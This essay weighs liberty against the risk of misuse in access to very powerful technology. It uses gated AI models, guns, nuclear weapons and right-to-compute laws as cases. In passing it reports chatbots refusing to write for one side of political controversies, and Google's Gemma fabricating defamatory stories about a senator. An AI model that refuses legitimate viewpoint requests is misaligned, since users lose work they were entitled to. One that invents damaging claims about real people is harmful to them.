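# Should dangerous powers be withheld from individuals? Liberty, misuse and access to very powerful technology

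## What does it mean to withhold a dangerous power from individuals?

Withholding a technology from people means keeping them from using it, whether through a ban, a licence, an identity check, a refusal to sell or a limit built into the product. States have long done this with poisons and explosives, and AI companies now do it with some of their own products. On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for access,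 and Anthropic decides whether to grant it. A private person who wants Mythos to test the security of a home network, or out of curiosity, can use only Fable.

That person very likely means no harm, but a few of the others who would ask for Mythos do mean harm, and a seller cannot easily tell them apart. Does people's right to liberty include a right to hold or use technologies powerful enough to kill or subjugate very many others? Is the likelihood that some would misuse them a good enough reason to keep them from everybody else? Misuse here means using them, on purpose or recklessly, in ways that violate other people's rights. Both questions are older than AI, and most of the arguments about them developed in debates about other things.

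Fable and Mythos are frontier models, which means they are among the most capable AI models of their time. Safeguards are limits built into an AI service to refuse, redirect or monitor dangerous requests. Some developers release open weights instead of running a service. They publish the model's files so that anyone can run and alter the model, and they cannot take the release back.

### Three senses of liberty

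Whether Anthropic has taken any liberty from the person with the home network depends on what liberty is. On the most familiar view, people are free when others do not get in their way. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), and it is also known as non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised 2026) gives the example of someone stuck at home, who is unfree to leave if another person has locked the door, but unable rather than unfree if a snowdrift has blocked it.

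Liberty as real ability counts the snowdrift too. What matters on this view is whether the person can in fact get out, so a shovel adds to their liberty as much as a key would. (Berlin's own contrast, positive liberty, was broader than this. It meant being master of one's own life, which takes in control over one's impulses as well as over one's circumstances.)

Lack of money is hard to place in either category. Berlin treated poverty as a mere inability, like an illness. G. A. Cohen and other philosophers disagreed. In the encyclopedia's example of their argument, someone who cannot pay for a jacket tries to walk out of the shop with it, and the shopkeeper, and then the police, will stop them. So a lack of money exposes people to interference, and a high price can keep a technology from most of the public even if no rule forbids them to have it.

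Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of republican freedom, thinks that both accounts are incomplete. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave may be able to do a great deal, but all of it depends on the master's goodwill. Republicans define freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. Defenders of non-interference reply that the slave is less free simply because interference is more probable, so no third concept is needed. Republicans answer that interference must be impossible, not just improbable. But by that standard nobody is free to walk down a street, since a stabbing is always possible. Republicans have therefore retreated to saying that it must be impossible to interfere *with impunity*, and critics ask how many stabbings the police would have to solve to meet that condition.

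This dispute matters for dangerous technology. On Pettit's view, someone who uses an AI service every day without a single refusal is still in a weak position if the company can cut them off for any reason it likes. But his view also counts against giving individuals dangerous powers, because a neighbour with a weapon that could destroy the city would dominate everyone in it, however gentle the neighbour was. Limiting domination to those who can interfere with impunity doesn't change this much, since the people who would punish the neighbour might be among the dead.

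The word "liberty" is best kept for non-interference, since that is what a ban most plainly takes away, and the other two can go by their own names. It also helps to spell out claims about liberty as the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967. He argued that every such claim has three parts: who is free, from what obstacle, and to do what. "The public is free to use AI" and "the public is denied AI" can then both be true in November 2026, because no obstacle stops the public from using Fable for ordinary work, but Anthropic's refusal stops it from running the same model without the safeguards.

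### Being free to get a thing and having it owed to you

Withholding a power from individuals can mean denying that they are entitled to receive it or taking away their freedom to acquire it. People are free to acquire something if nobody interferes when they make it or buy it from a willing seller, and entitled to receive it if somebody has a duty to provide it. A person may be free to buy a piano, for example, though nobody owes them one. By refusing to sell Mythos to the public, Anthropic denies that the public is entitled to it, but the refusal by itself leaves people free to look for a similar model elsewhere or build one. A government that ordered every company to refuse would take away the freedom to acquire.

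The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill saw the second kind of case as a question of liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that when a law aims to make a commodity impossible or difficult to get, the objection is that it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the producer's or seller's. His examples included limits on the sale of poisons and China's prohibition on importing opium. These are legal restrictions, unlike a shop's own decision not to stock poison.

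The distinction between refusing to supply something and banning it is not always clear. If only two or three companies can make a thing, their refusals together come close to a ban, and the law would apply to anyone who copied Mythos's files without permission, just as it would to the person with the jacket. But the distinction still determines who has to justify what. Anyone who wants to stop a willing seller from supplying a willing buyer owes both of them a reason, while anyone who demands a supply has to show who owes it to them and why.

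### Mill's harm principle

Under Mill's harm principle, power may rightfully be exercised over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Their own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Even harm to others, or the probability of it, does not always justify interference.

The words "or the probability of it" matter a great deal here, since almost everyone who asks for a dangerous technology has so far harmed nobody. Mill thought governments may act before a crime as well as after it, but he considered this preventive power far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost every legitimate freedom could fairly be described as making some crime easier.

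### Forms of access, forms of withholding

People can relate to a technology in four ways. They can own it, with a legal right to control and sell it. They can hold a working copy without owning it, for example by downloading an open-weight model under the developer's licence or by stealing a model. They can use it through a service, whose provider sees their requests and can refuse them or cut off access. Or they can benefit from its results without using it, as a patient does when taking a drug that researchers found with an AI model. Only the first three are forms of access, though for many purposes people care about the results.

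Which of these forms of access a person can reasonably ask for depends on why they want it. Someone who wants to be cured of a disease needs only the technology's results. A scientist who wants to find the cure needs to use the technology, but access through a service may be enough. Someone who doesn't want to depend on anyone's permission needs their own copy, which is also the form of access that others find hardest to supervise or revoke.

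Restrictions also come in degrees, and Mill's discussion of poison sales is still a good guide to the milder ones. He had no objection to a warning label, since no buyer could object to knowing that the product is poisonous. He also accepted a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, with a witness present if there is no prescription. Neither measure withholds the poison. The register works by making it hard to use the poison criminally without being caught, so it depends on the poisoner fearing detection and on the courts surviving the crime. Mill would not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He thought a total ban would be right only if people bought poisons solely for murder.

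The weakest measure that counts as withholding is a limit built into the product. Everyone can have the product, but it will not do certain things. Fable has such limits, and they can be tightened or loosened. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut an earlier version's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Vetting is stricter, since only people or organisations that have passed a check may use the full product, as with Mythos. A licence works similarly but has the force of law, and the state can attach conditions to it and revoke it. Mill accepted licences for selling alcohol to be drunk on the premises, but he objected to capping the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because that inconvenienced everyone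 when only some would misuse them.

An even stricter measure is to refuse to supply anyone. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) describes how Anthropic briefly did this in June 2026 to comply with a government order that cited national security. A ban on possession goes further, because it also covers people who already have the technology or could make it themselves. The strictest measure is to stop the research, so that the technology never exists.

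The ranking is a rough one. To a virologist, a built-in limit that blocks virology may be as bad as a ban.

### What makes a power dangerous

The powers at issue are dangerous in a more particular way than kitchen knives and cars, which kill people but which hardly anyone proposes to keep from the public. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin": something simple, cheap and easy to follow, with which a person or small group of ordinary education and means could do catastrophic damage to humanity. The damage must be on that scale. Nielsen observes that when Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people, the response was grief and perhaps new laws, but humanity was never in danger. The recipe must also be cheap and easy, which rules out nuclear weapons for now, because no ordinary person could afford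 or assemble one.

The remaining feature is that the good and bad uses cannot be separated. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 of useful and harmful techniques that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If they could be separated, withholding would sacrifice little, because the harmful uses could be banned while the useful ones stayed available. Computer security is a current example. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, points out that the same AI tools can help people attack computer systems and defend them.

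How dangerous a technology is depends partly on the defenses against it. A germ that would devastate one population is harmless to another that has immunity, and a missile is a smaller threat if somebody has already built an effective shield. But Nielsen allows that some recipes may be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.

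*Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is the best-known statement of the worry that such powers would end up in private hands. Joy argued that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, closely guarded information or large installations, so in practice it was mostly states that could make them. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The result, he wrote, would be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy was thinking of people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's in seventeen years of posting and planting bombs. Joy remarked that we are lucky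 Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Joy thought that nanotechnology's "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, were quite likely within twenty years, but 2020 passed without them. The comparison does not depend on nanotechnology, though, because any one technology with the right features would support it. Joy's essay also reprints a passage by Kaczynski that describes the opposite danger, in which a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines and everyone else lives at its mercy.

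The phrase most often attached to this fear, "god-like technology", came later, from the biologist E. O. Wilson. In 2009 an interviewer asked him whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* reports that he said yes, if we are honest and smart, but that the trouble is "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He used nearly the same words in a 2012 book, quoted in the Washington Independent Review of Books' *The Social Conquest of Earth*. Wilson was talking about humanity as a whole, and his remark would hold even if only governments had the technology. When the phrase is joined to Joy's fear, it has a narrower meaning, which is technology that gives *its user* power over the lives of very many people.

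People disagree about whether anything cheap and easy will ever fit that description. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that he knew of no recipe for ruin, but he expects someone to find one if science continues as it has. A similar expectation underlies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen admits that this is more an intuition than an argument. He also suspects that it depends on people's training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much may be left to discover in matter that many economists lack, while economists understand scarcity better than physicists do.

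## Does a right to liberty include a right to powerful technology?

Whether or not anyone ever finds a recipe for ruin, companies and governments already keep some powerful technologies from the public, and people who want them can reasonably ask by what right. The best argument on their side is short:

1. People may do as they choose unless somebody shows a good enough reason to stop them.
2. Acquiring a tool, or keeping one, does not harm anyone.
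3. So whoever would prevent people from acquiring a tool, however powerful, must justify doing so.

Premise 1 is the presumption of liberty. Mill stated it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". This premise almost establishes the conclusion by itself, since it covers every choice that people might make. Premise 2 blocks the quickest way to meet the burden, which would be to point to a victim. The conclusion establishes only who has to give reasons, not how good those reasons must be.

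Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. In *Gun Control* (2000), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims a *fundamental* right. They must show that the right protects a fundamental interest and be ready to answer the objection that it harms society, and he doubts that defenders of gun ownership can do either. This does not quite contradict premise 1, because people might be presumptively free to own guns without having a fundamental right to them. The liberal philosopher John Rawls, for example, accepted a general presumption against restricting conduct without sufficient reason, but gave special priority only to a list of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and speech. On his view, a ban on a technology always needs a reason, but an ordinary reason may be enough if people don't need the technology to exercise any of those basic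 liberties.

Some libertarians firmly defend premise 2. Lester Hunt, whose essay on guns the Mises Institute discusses in its *Friday Philosophy* column, thinks that people have a right to do anything that involves no violence or threat of violence against others, and that merely owning a gun involves neither. Those who deny premise 2 think that people can wrong others without hurting them, by exposing them to a serious risk or by holding unchecked power over them. These objections have little force against the owner of a hunting rifle but a great deal against the owner of something that could kill everyone in town, so premise 2 is much easier to defend for some tools than for others.

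Many supporters of bans accept the whole argument and say they have met the burden. A company that declines to sell a product can also accept it and reply that it hasn't prevented anyone from doing anything.

The presumption alone protects access only weakly, because it protects trivial choices, such as which hat to wear, in the same way. People who want stronger protection have to connect the technology to something more important, and there are four main ways to try.

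### Access as a means of self-defence

Michael Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, gives the most careful version of the claim that people have a right to a dangerous tool because of what they need it for. He calls a right derivative if at least some of its weight comes from another right, usually because it is a means to that other right. He thinks the right to own a gun has some independent weight but is also derivative, because it serves the right of self-defence, which in turn serves the right to life. He also considers it a prima facie right, meaning that it always counts for something but strong enough reasons can override it. He doubts that any rights are absolute.

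Huemer begins with conduct that nobody has even a prima facie right to engage in, such as harming others, imposing excessive risks on them, or acting in a way that reasonably appears to show an intention to do either. He argues that normal gun ownership is none of these. About 77 million Americans owned guns when he wrote, and firearms accidents killed about 0.3 people per 100,000, a fiftieth of the rate for car accidents. Ordinary owners also rarely lose their tempers and shoot someone. In the 75 largest American counties in 1988, more than 89% of adult murderers already had criminal records. The state may be unable to tell in advance which owners will turn out to be criminals, but Huemer treats that as a possible reason to override the right, not as proof that the right doesn't exist.

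To show how weighty the right is, Huemer imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for the gun beside the bed, but an accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. The accomplice has not killed anyone, yet what he did seems nearly as bad as murder. Huemer thinks a general ban on guns is comparable, since some of the people who had to give up their guns would predictably die for lack of them, and he doesn't think it matters that the government cannot identify them beforehand.

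Huemer thinks the right gives way only if a ban saves many times more lives than are lost because of it, though he does not say how many times. Most people who believe in rights think it wrong to murder one person even to prevent several other killings. A judge, for instance, should not sentence an innocent defendant to death to stop a riot in which several people would die. If a ban that predictably leads to deaths is morally like murder, it too is wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to. C'zar Bernstein makes the general point in *Arguing About Guns* that bad consequences override a right only if they outweigh its "trump-value".

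Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject Huemer's starting claim about murder. Others can question the facts. Huemer cites evidence that American jurisdictions with stricter gun laws tend to have more crime. An essay in Oxford's *Practical Ethics* replies that this evidence shows at most what happens when cooperative people surrender their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. A ban that also disarmed the criminals might do better.

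Even if Huemer is right about guns, his argument gives much weaker support to a right to more powerful technology. He concedes that nobody has a right to impose excessive risks, and the accident and crime figures showing that gun owners don't do so can't establish the same for owners of something that would kill a hundred thousand people if misused once. Defenders of gun rights also tend to claim a right only to a *reasonable* means of self-defence, as an essay in Public Discourse puts it, and a weapon that kills everyone in the neighbourhood along with the burglar is not reasonable. For both reasons, the case for gun rights does not extend to private nuclear weapons.

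The argument is stronger for tools that are mainly defensive. If attackers have strong AI models, someone who wants Mythos to find the holes in their home network before an attacker does is defending themselves fairly literally. The strength of their claim depends on their alternatives. Huemer considers an accomplice who takes away only the victim's best means of defence, and judges this less wrong but still very wrong. So a person who can defend the network nearly as well with Fable, or by installing updates that others wrote with Mythos, has only a weak claim.

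### Property in what one has made or bought

Someone who builds a powerful computer from parts they bought seems to have a better claim to it than someone who merely wants one. Huemer observes that he would still have some claim to his car even if taking it and giving it to someone else increased total welfare. A government that confiscates the computer must likewise justify overriding its builder's claim.

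But owning something has never meant being allowed to do whatever you like with it. In a well-known 1961 account of ownership, the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré included a prohibition on harmful use among its normal features. Some things are so dangerous that people object to anyone keeping them, even the person who made them. A chemist who makes nerve gas in a garage from lawfully bought ingredients can't keep it on the grounds that making it took work.

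Property is also an awkward basis for a right of access, because most people who want access to a technology don't own it. Anthropic made Mythos, so if people own what they make, Anthropic may presumably refuse to sell it. The argument therefore protects people who already have a technology or can build it, such as a hobbyist running an open-weight model on a home computer, but it does not entitle a neighbour who cannot afford a computer to one.

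### Freedom of thought and information

A chatbot supplies information and helps people to think, so restricting one may restrict something more important than the use of a machine. The philosopher Étienne Brown examines this possibility in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He imagines two laws. The first bans marketing chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example by giving detailed instructions for building weapons. The second bans marketing a chatbot unless its developer can show that it is politically unbiased. People could still type whatever they liked under both laws, so it is unclear whose freedom of expression either law could violate.

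Brown sets aside the chatbots themselves, which arguably cannot have moral rights unless they are conscious. He leaves open whether a company expresses anything by training a model to refuse, though the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about how social media platforms moderate content, suggests that it does. That leaves the users' freedom of expression, which people commonly understand to include seeking and receiving information. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects receiving information "without interference by public authority".

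It is less clear what this right demands. Brown draws on Rubén Marciel, who bases the right on two interests of citizens in a democracy. They have an interest in being informed well enough to advance their political views competently, and in having fellow citizens who are informed well enough not to advance harmful or unjust policies. Both imagined laws violate the right if governments serve those interests best by leaving information alone, but they might be ways of carrying out a government's duty if it has a positive duty to improve the information that reaches the public. Brown concludes that the right people invoke against AI regulation might require such regulation. He adds that a law could be justified even if it violates the right, and that safety rules may be an example.

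Marciel's two interests also suggest a way to sort requests. Voters have a strong interest in hearing both sides of a controversy, but hardly any need, as voters, to know how to make a nerve agent. By this measure, some refusals look bad. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* describes tests in which major chatbots readily wrote in support of one side on transgender rights and on European colonialism but refused to write for the other. Such refusals don't protect anyone from a weapon, so the argument from information is strongest for the least dangerous requests. It also barely applies to AI systems that act for their users, since someone whose AI agent breaks into a company's network has done more than receive information.

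### Self-development

The remaining argument is that people need to try things for themselves to become capable adults. Mill made it in *On Liberty*, comparing mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. The American free-speech organisation FIRE applies a similar idea to proposals to regulate chatbots, arguing that adulthood presumes a capacity for judgment, "including the freedom to err". Huemer also makes a version of the argument. He writes that recreational shooting is a way of life for many gun owners, and that a gun ban would be a major interference with their plans for their lives, whether or not they ever need to defend themselves.

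This is probably the best argument for the person who wants Mythos out of curiosity, and it is stronger than it sounds, because plenty of scientists and programmers started by taking apart things that nobody thought they needed. But it supports access to a rich supply of tools and problems more than access to any particular one. Someone who cannot experiment with dangerous viruses can still learn a lot of biology from harmless ones. The freedom to err is also easiest to defend when the person who errs suffers most of the harm, as when an amateur wrecks their own computer and learns something from it. An amateur who accidentally releases a virus harms other people.

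### Liberties that everyone can have at once

All four arguments support some access, but none sets a limit on it. Three philosophers who disagreed about a great deal shared a test that helps set one. A liberty that people claim for themselves must be one that everyone can have together. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Herbert Spencer, a Victorian defender of minimal government, wrote in *Social Statics* (1851) that people may do whatever they like as long as they do not infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. Rawls's first principle of justice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave each person an equal right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others.

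A printing press easily passes this test. One person's printing does not stop anyone else from printing. Printers can libel people or copy their books, but laws against both deal with that without taking away anyone's press.

Cars need more rules. If all drivers went wherever and as fast as they liked, few would get across town. But everybody can have the liberty to drive on the same side of the road, below a speed limit, after passing a driving test. Drivers still endanger one another and people nearby, and some people die, but a fatal crash leaves the rest of the town with all the liberties it had before.

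Suppose a device can destroy the city. Spencer's rule clearly excludes a liberty to use it, because one person's use would end every other liberty the residents have. Whether the rule also excludes keeping one is harder to judge. Read literally, it seems to allow a million residents to each keep a device in a cupboard, because they wouldn't stop anyone from doing anything as long as nobody pressed the button.

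There are two reasons to think that holding the device fails as well. The first is the republican complaint about a neighbour with such a weapon, which also fits Kant's description of freedom as independence from being constrained by another's choice. Someone who cares only about actual interference might not accept that reason, but the second should persuade them too. If even one of the million residents ever uses the device, that will destroy the city and end the liberty to hold the device, so the residents cannot count on having that liberty together for long.

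Gun owners may object that a similar argument would justify disarming them, since everyone in an armed town is to some extent at the mercy of everyone else. The argument would have some force against gun ownership, but less, because people can run from a gunman or fight back, and the town survives the attack. Since the difference is one of degree, the test gives no exact point at which a weapon becomes too powerful.

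It has another weakness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in a 1973 criticism of Rawls. Liberties conflict, and we often can't say which set of them is more extensive without first judging how much each one matters to people. That judgment is easy for the device, because nearly everybody would give up the liberty to own one rather than risk being killed and losing all their other liberties. It is much harder to judge whether a biologist should be allowed to use an AI model to study a virus that could start a pandemic.

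The test is useful because it separates the uses of a single technology. "The liberty to use an AI model" is too broad a description. Everyone can be free to use a model to translate a letter or check their own software for faults without anyone losing anything, but they cannot all be free to make a plague with it. Equal liberty may therefore exclude the power to destroy and still protect most of what people want the technology for. A government that banned the whole technology to stop the destructive use would take away liberties that everyone could have had.

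The test helps in practice only to the extent that someone can separate harmless uses from harmful ones. A company that offers a model as a service can try to do this with safeguards, though Anthropic's large reduction in its biology blocks in August 2026 shows how many harmless uses crude safeguards can stop. People who have their own copy of a model can remove its limits, so for models with destructive abilities, the test supports access through a service more readily than open weights. Where harmless and harmful uses require exactly the same knowledge, as in some virology, the test can't settle the question, and we can only weigh the benefits of access against the risks.

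### When a company declines to sell

The argument from the presumption of liberty is about preventing people from acquiring things, and Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos does not by itself do that. In Huemer's example, the accomplice snatches the gun. A neighbour who refuses to lend his own gun to a frightened householder may be behaving badly, but the householder is still free to get one elsewhere.

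A company's right to withhold a powerful technology may depend on whether people have an alternative. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because his ownership leaves other people worse off. He thought a medical researcher who invents a drug may set any terms or refuse to sell it, because the chemicals are still available to others. A frontier model seems more like the drug, because the public has lost nothing it had before. But if a few companies bought so many of the world's advanced chips that hardly anyone else could train a comparable model, they would start to resemble the waterhole's owner.

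For anyone who cares about non-domination, the number of suppliers matters even when no one controls the only source of something essential. A customer who quarrels with one of thirty bakers can easily go to another, but a security consultant who depends on one of two or three AI companies has to stay on good terms with it. The consultant has a real complaint, but it doesn't automatically follow that the company must supply everyone. English and American common law long required innkeepers and carriers to accept all comers, but let them turn away dangerous people. A company with few competitors might similarly owe its customers fair rules and reasons for refusing them, and still be entitled to refuse.

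The answer is completely different when a government orders the restriction, because the state must then justify it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply with a government order. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that by July the Trump administration had also restricted or delayed the release of cutting-edge models on national-security grounds. Those grounds may well be good, but the government has to show that they are.

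It is harder to tell whether an official's request restricts liberty. Jacob Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* describes a Senate hearing where a Google executive explained that AI models sometimes make things up. Google's model Gemma had fabricated defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn, who replied that the company should shut it down. Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. One senator cannot give Google orders, and the company may have had its own reasons to withdraw a model that defamed people, so the timing alone does not prove coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats to coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. For liberty more generally, the test is whether the company would have kept supplying its customers if it had known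 it could refuse the official without consequences. If it would have, the official has prevented the sale, even though the company announced the decision.

### The "right to compute" laws

Some American legislators have tried to write the presumption of liberty into law for computers. Montana was the first state to do so. Its governor, Greg Gianforte, signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Where these actions infringe the rights to property and free expression, the government must limit them to what is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of these resources is very broad, covering hardware,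 software, algorithms, networks, cryptography, machine learning and even analogue tools.

The test is close to strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard that US courts apply to laws that burden constitutional rights. A compelling interest must be an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples: requiring risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centres. The list does not include weapons or mass killing, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would very probably accept that preventing the destruction of a city is a compelling interest.

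The act also imposes one duty, requiring anyone who runs critical infrastructure with an AI system that makes consequential decisions to have a reasonable risk management policy. The original bill would have required a means of shutting such systems down, but the legislature replaced that requirement with the policy.

Adam Thierer, an advocate of these laws, says in the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof" for innovators. Representative Keith Ammon, who proposed a similar measure in New Hampshire, went further and likened it to "the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment", according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The two comparisons have different implications, because a society can accommodate everyone having a press much more easily than everyone having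 a gun.

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Taylor Barkley and Chinault give several examples of infringement, including a family that needs special approval because its home server or local AI system is too powerful. They want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They object to California's SB 1047, a bill that tied duties to the scale of an AI system, even though its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers. Regulating only conduct is sensible for most computing, but it works poorly for a capability whose first misuse would be a catastrophe, because punishment would come too late to protect the victims. A rule about that one capability could then be the narrowest that works, and so could pass Montana's test.

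Few states have followed Montana. Barkley and Chinault's survey during the 2026 legislative session lists Montana's act as the only one in force. An Idaho bill died in committee, as Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports, and South Dakota's legislators considered a measure. New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment proposed in 2025, and an ordinary bill reached a vote in the state's Senate in May 2026 but ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators also introduced bills in South Carolina and Ohio. The Ohio bill is in a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. More bills may come, since the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators to copy, offers a model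 act nearly identical to Montana's.

Critics cited by Gizmodo warn that the laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. The Montana act also protects individuals less than its name suggests. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can amend it or pass an exception. It covers only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. It doesn't change intellectual property law, so nobody in Montana may copy Mythos without permission. Most importantly, it binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it doesn't apply to the AI companies and the federal government, whose decisions kept the strongest models from the public in 2026.

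## If people may own guns, why not a nuclear bomb?

Anyone who compares a right to compute to the right to bear arms, as Ammon did, faces the old question of why people may own rifles but not nuclear bombs. In *A Dissenting View on Guns*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Christopher Freiman imagines a brilliant scientist called Bobby who builds a working atomic bomb in his garage. Bobby accepts the non-aggression principle, the libertarian rule that nobody may use or threaten force against other people or their property except in defence, and he has no plans to attack anyone. He is proud of the bomb and keeps it on his mantelpiece only as a trophy.

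Nearly everyone would take the bomb away from Bobby. But Freiman argues that three common defenses of gun ownership seem to imply that he may keep it. Bobby could defend his home by putting up a sign that warns burglars he will bomb them. If it matters that he would die too, suppose he has a shelter, or that he relies instead on a lethal airborne germ to which he is immune. The bomb is also his property, since he acquired the materials honestly and built it himself. And if armed citizens are harder to oppress, a bomb must deter a government at least as well as a handgun does.

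Freiman thinks we may take the bomb anyway, because the risk to other people is intolerable. He concludes that arguments about rights cannot settle gun control, and that we should decide it by weighing costs and benefits, including whether wide access to guns raises or lowers the risk of violent death. He takes no position on the answer.

He treats the argument from tyranny too briefly. Farrell (2004), in *Dad's Nuke*, discusses a short story by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about a society without a government that borders ordinary states. On Farrell's reading, its members may need their own nuclear weapons to keep those states from invading. Bombs are much less useful against a tyrant at home. Murray Rothbard, an economist and a founder of free-market anarchism, observed that neither side in a revolution can use nuclear weapons, because both live on the same territory. A citizen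 might still frighten the government with one, but he would also be threatening the people living near him.

Freiman's conclusion holds against people who think these rights have no limits, but not against Huemer, who accepts that nobody has a right to impose excessive risks. Bobby's neighbours can claim a right not to be put in intolerable danger without adding up anyone's costs and benefits. But they have to explain what makes the bomb different from a rifle, and libertarians have been arguing about that since the 1960s.

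### Weapons that nobody can aim

Most later writers start from the answer Rothbard (1963) gave in *War, Peace, and the State*. If Smith robs Jones, Jones may use force against Smith, but he may not bomb a building full of other people to stop him or fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. Rothbard argued that defending your own liberty doesn't entitle you to kill bystanders. A careful person can hit only the aggressor with a bow or a rifle, but nobody can do that with a nuclear bomb, except in the very rare case where everyone in a vast area is a criminal. He concluded that we must condemn the existence of such weapons, whatever their owners intend. He meant governments' weapons above all, and he included ordinary aerial bombs.

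This answers the argument from self-defence, which in any case supports a right only to reasonable means. Farrell objects that some small battlefield weapons can be aimed, but Rothbard could allow those weapons and still exclude a bomb that would destroy a town.

Bobby isn't going to use his bomb, so even if nobody may set one off, it doesn't follow that he may not have one. Patrick Tinsley, a libertarian lawyer, tries to link having a bomb to using it. He argues in Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* that governments use their warheads all the time, just as a robber uses a gun without firing it. That seems right about a government that keeps missiles ready to frighten other governments. A commenter on Farrell's post suggests that merely having a nuclear weapon amounts to brandishing it at everyone in the blast radius, which would cover Bobby too. But people brandish weapons to frighten others,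 and Bobby's trophy can't frighten neighbours who have never heard of it. If they have a complaint about a secret bomb, it must be that it puts them in danger, not that he has threatened them.

### More people, smaller weapons

Whether a weapon's damage can be confined to attackers depends partly on who else is nearby. Block and Block (2000) base a general rule on this in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*. They begin with Rothbard's test, which allows bazookas, tanks and even battleships because their owners can aim them. The test doesn't require perfect accuracy, since that would rule out even baseball bats.

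They then notice that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a meteor headed for Earth without hurting any bystanders, so not every possible use of it is aggressive. To keep such bombs out of city basements, they add that the owner must also have the means to launch one into space, which costs billions of dollars.

Their general rule is that the denser the population, the less powerful the weapons people may own. They draw it as a falling curve, with weapons from fingernails to the hydrogen bomb on one axis and places from outer space to a crowded phone booth on the other. If power and density could be measured on suitable scales, which they don't claim, the boundary would be

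power × density = a constant,

so twice the density would mean half the permitted power. On a Jupiter with a thousand evenly spaced inhabitants, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement. (Each would have more room than the whole of Asia.) In the Sahara, a person might own a great deal of TNT, or conceivably a "clean" bomb without fallout. In a world as packed as the phone booth, even pistols would be illegal, and perhaps knives, because nobody could use one without hurting a bystander.

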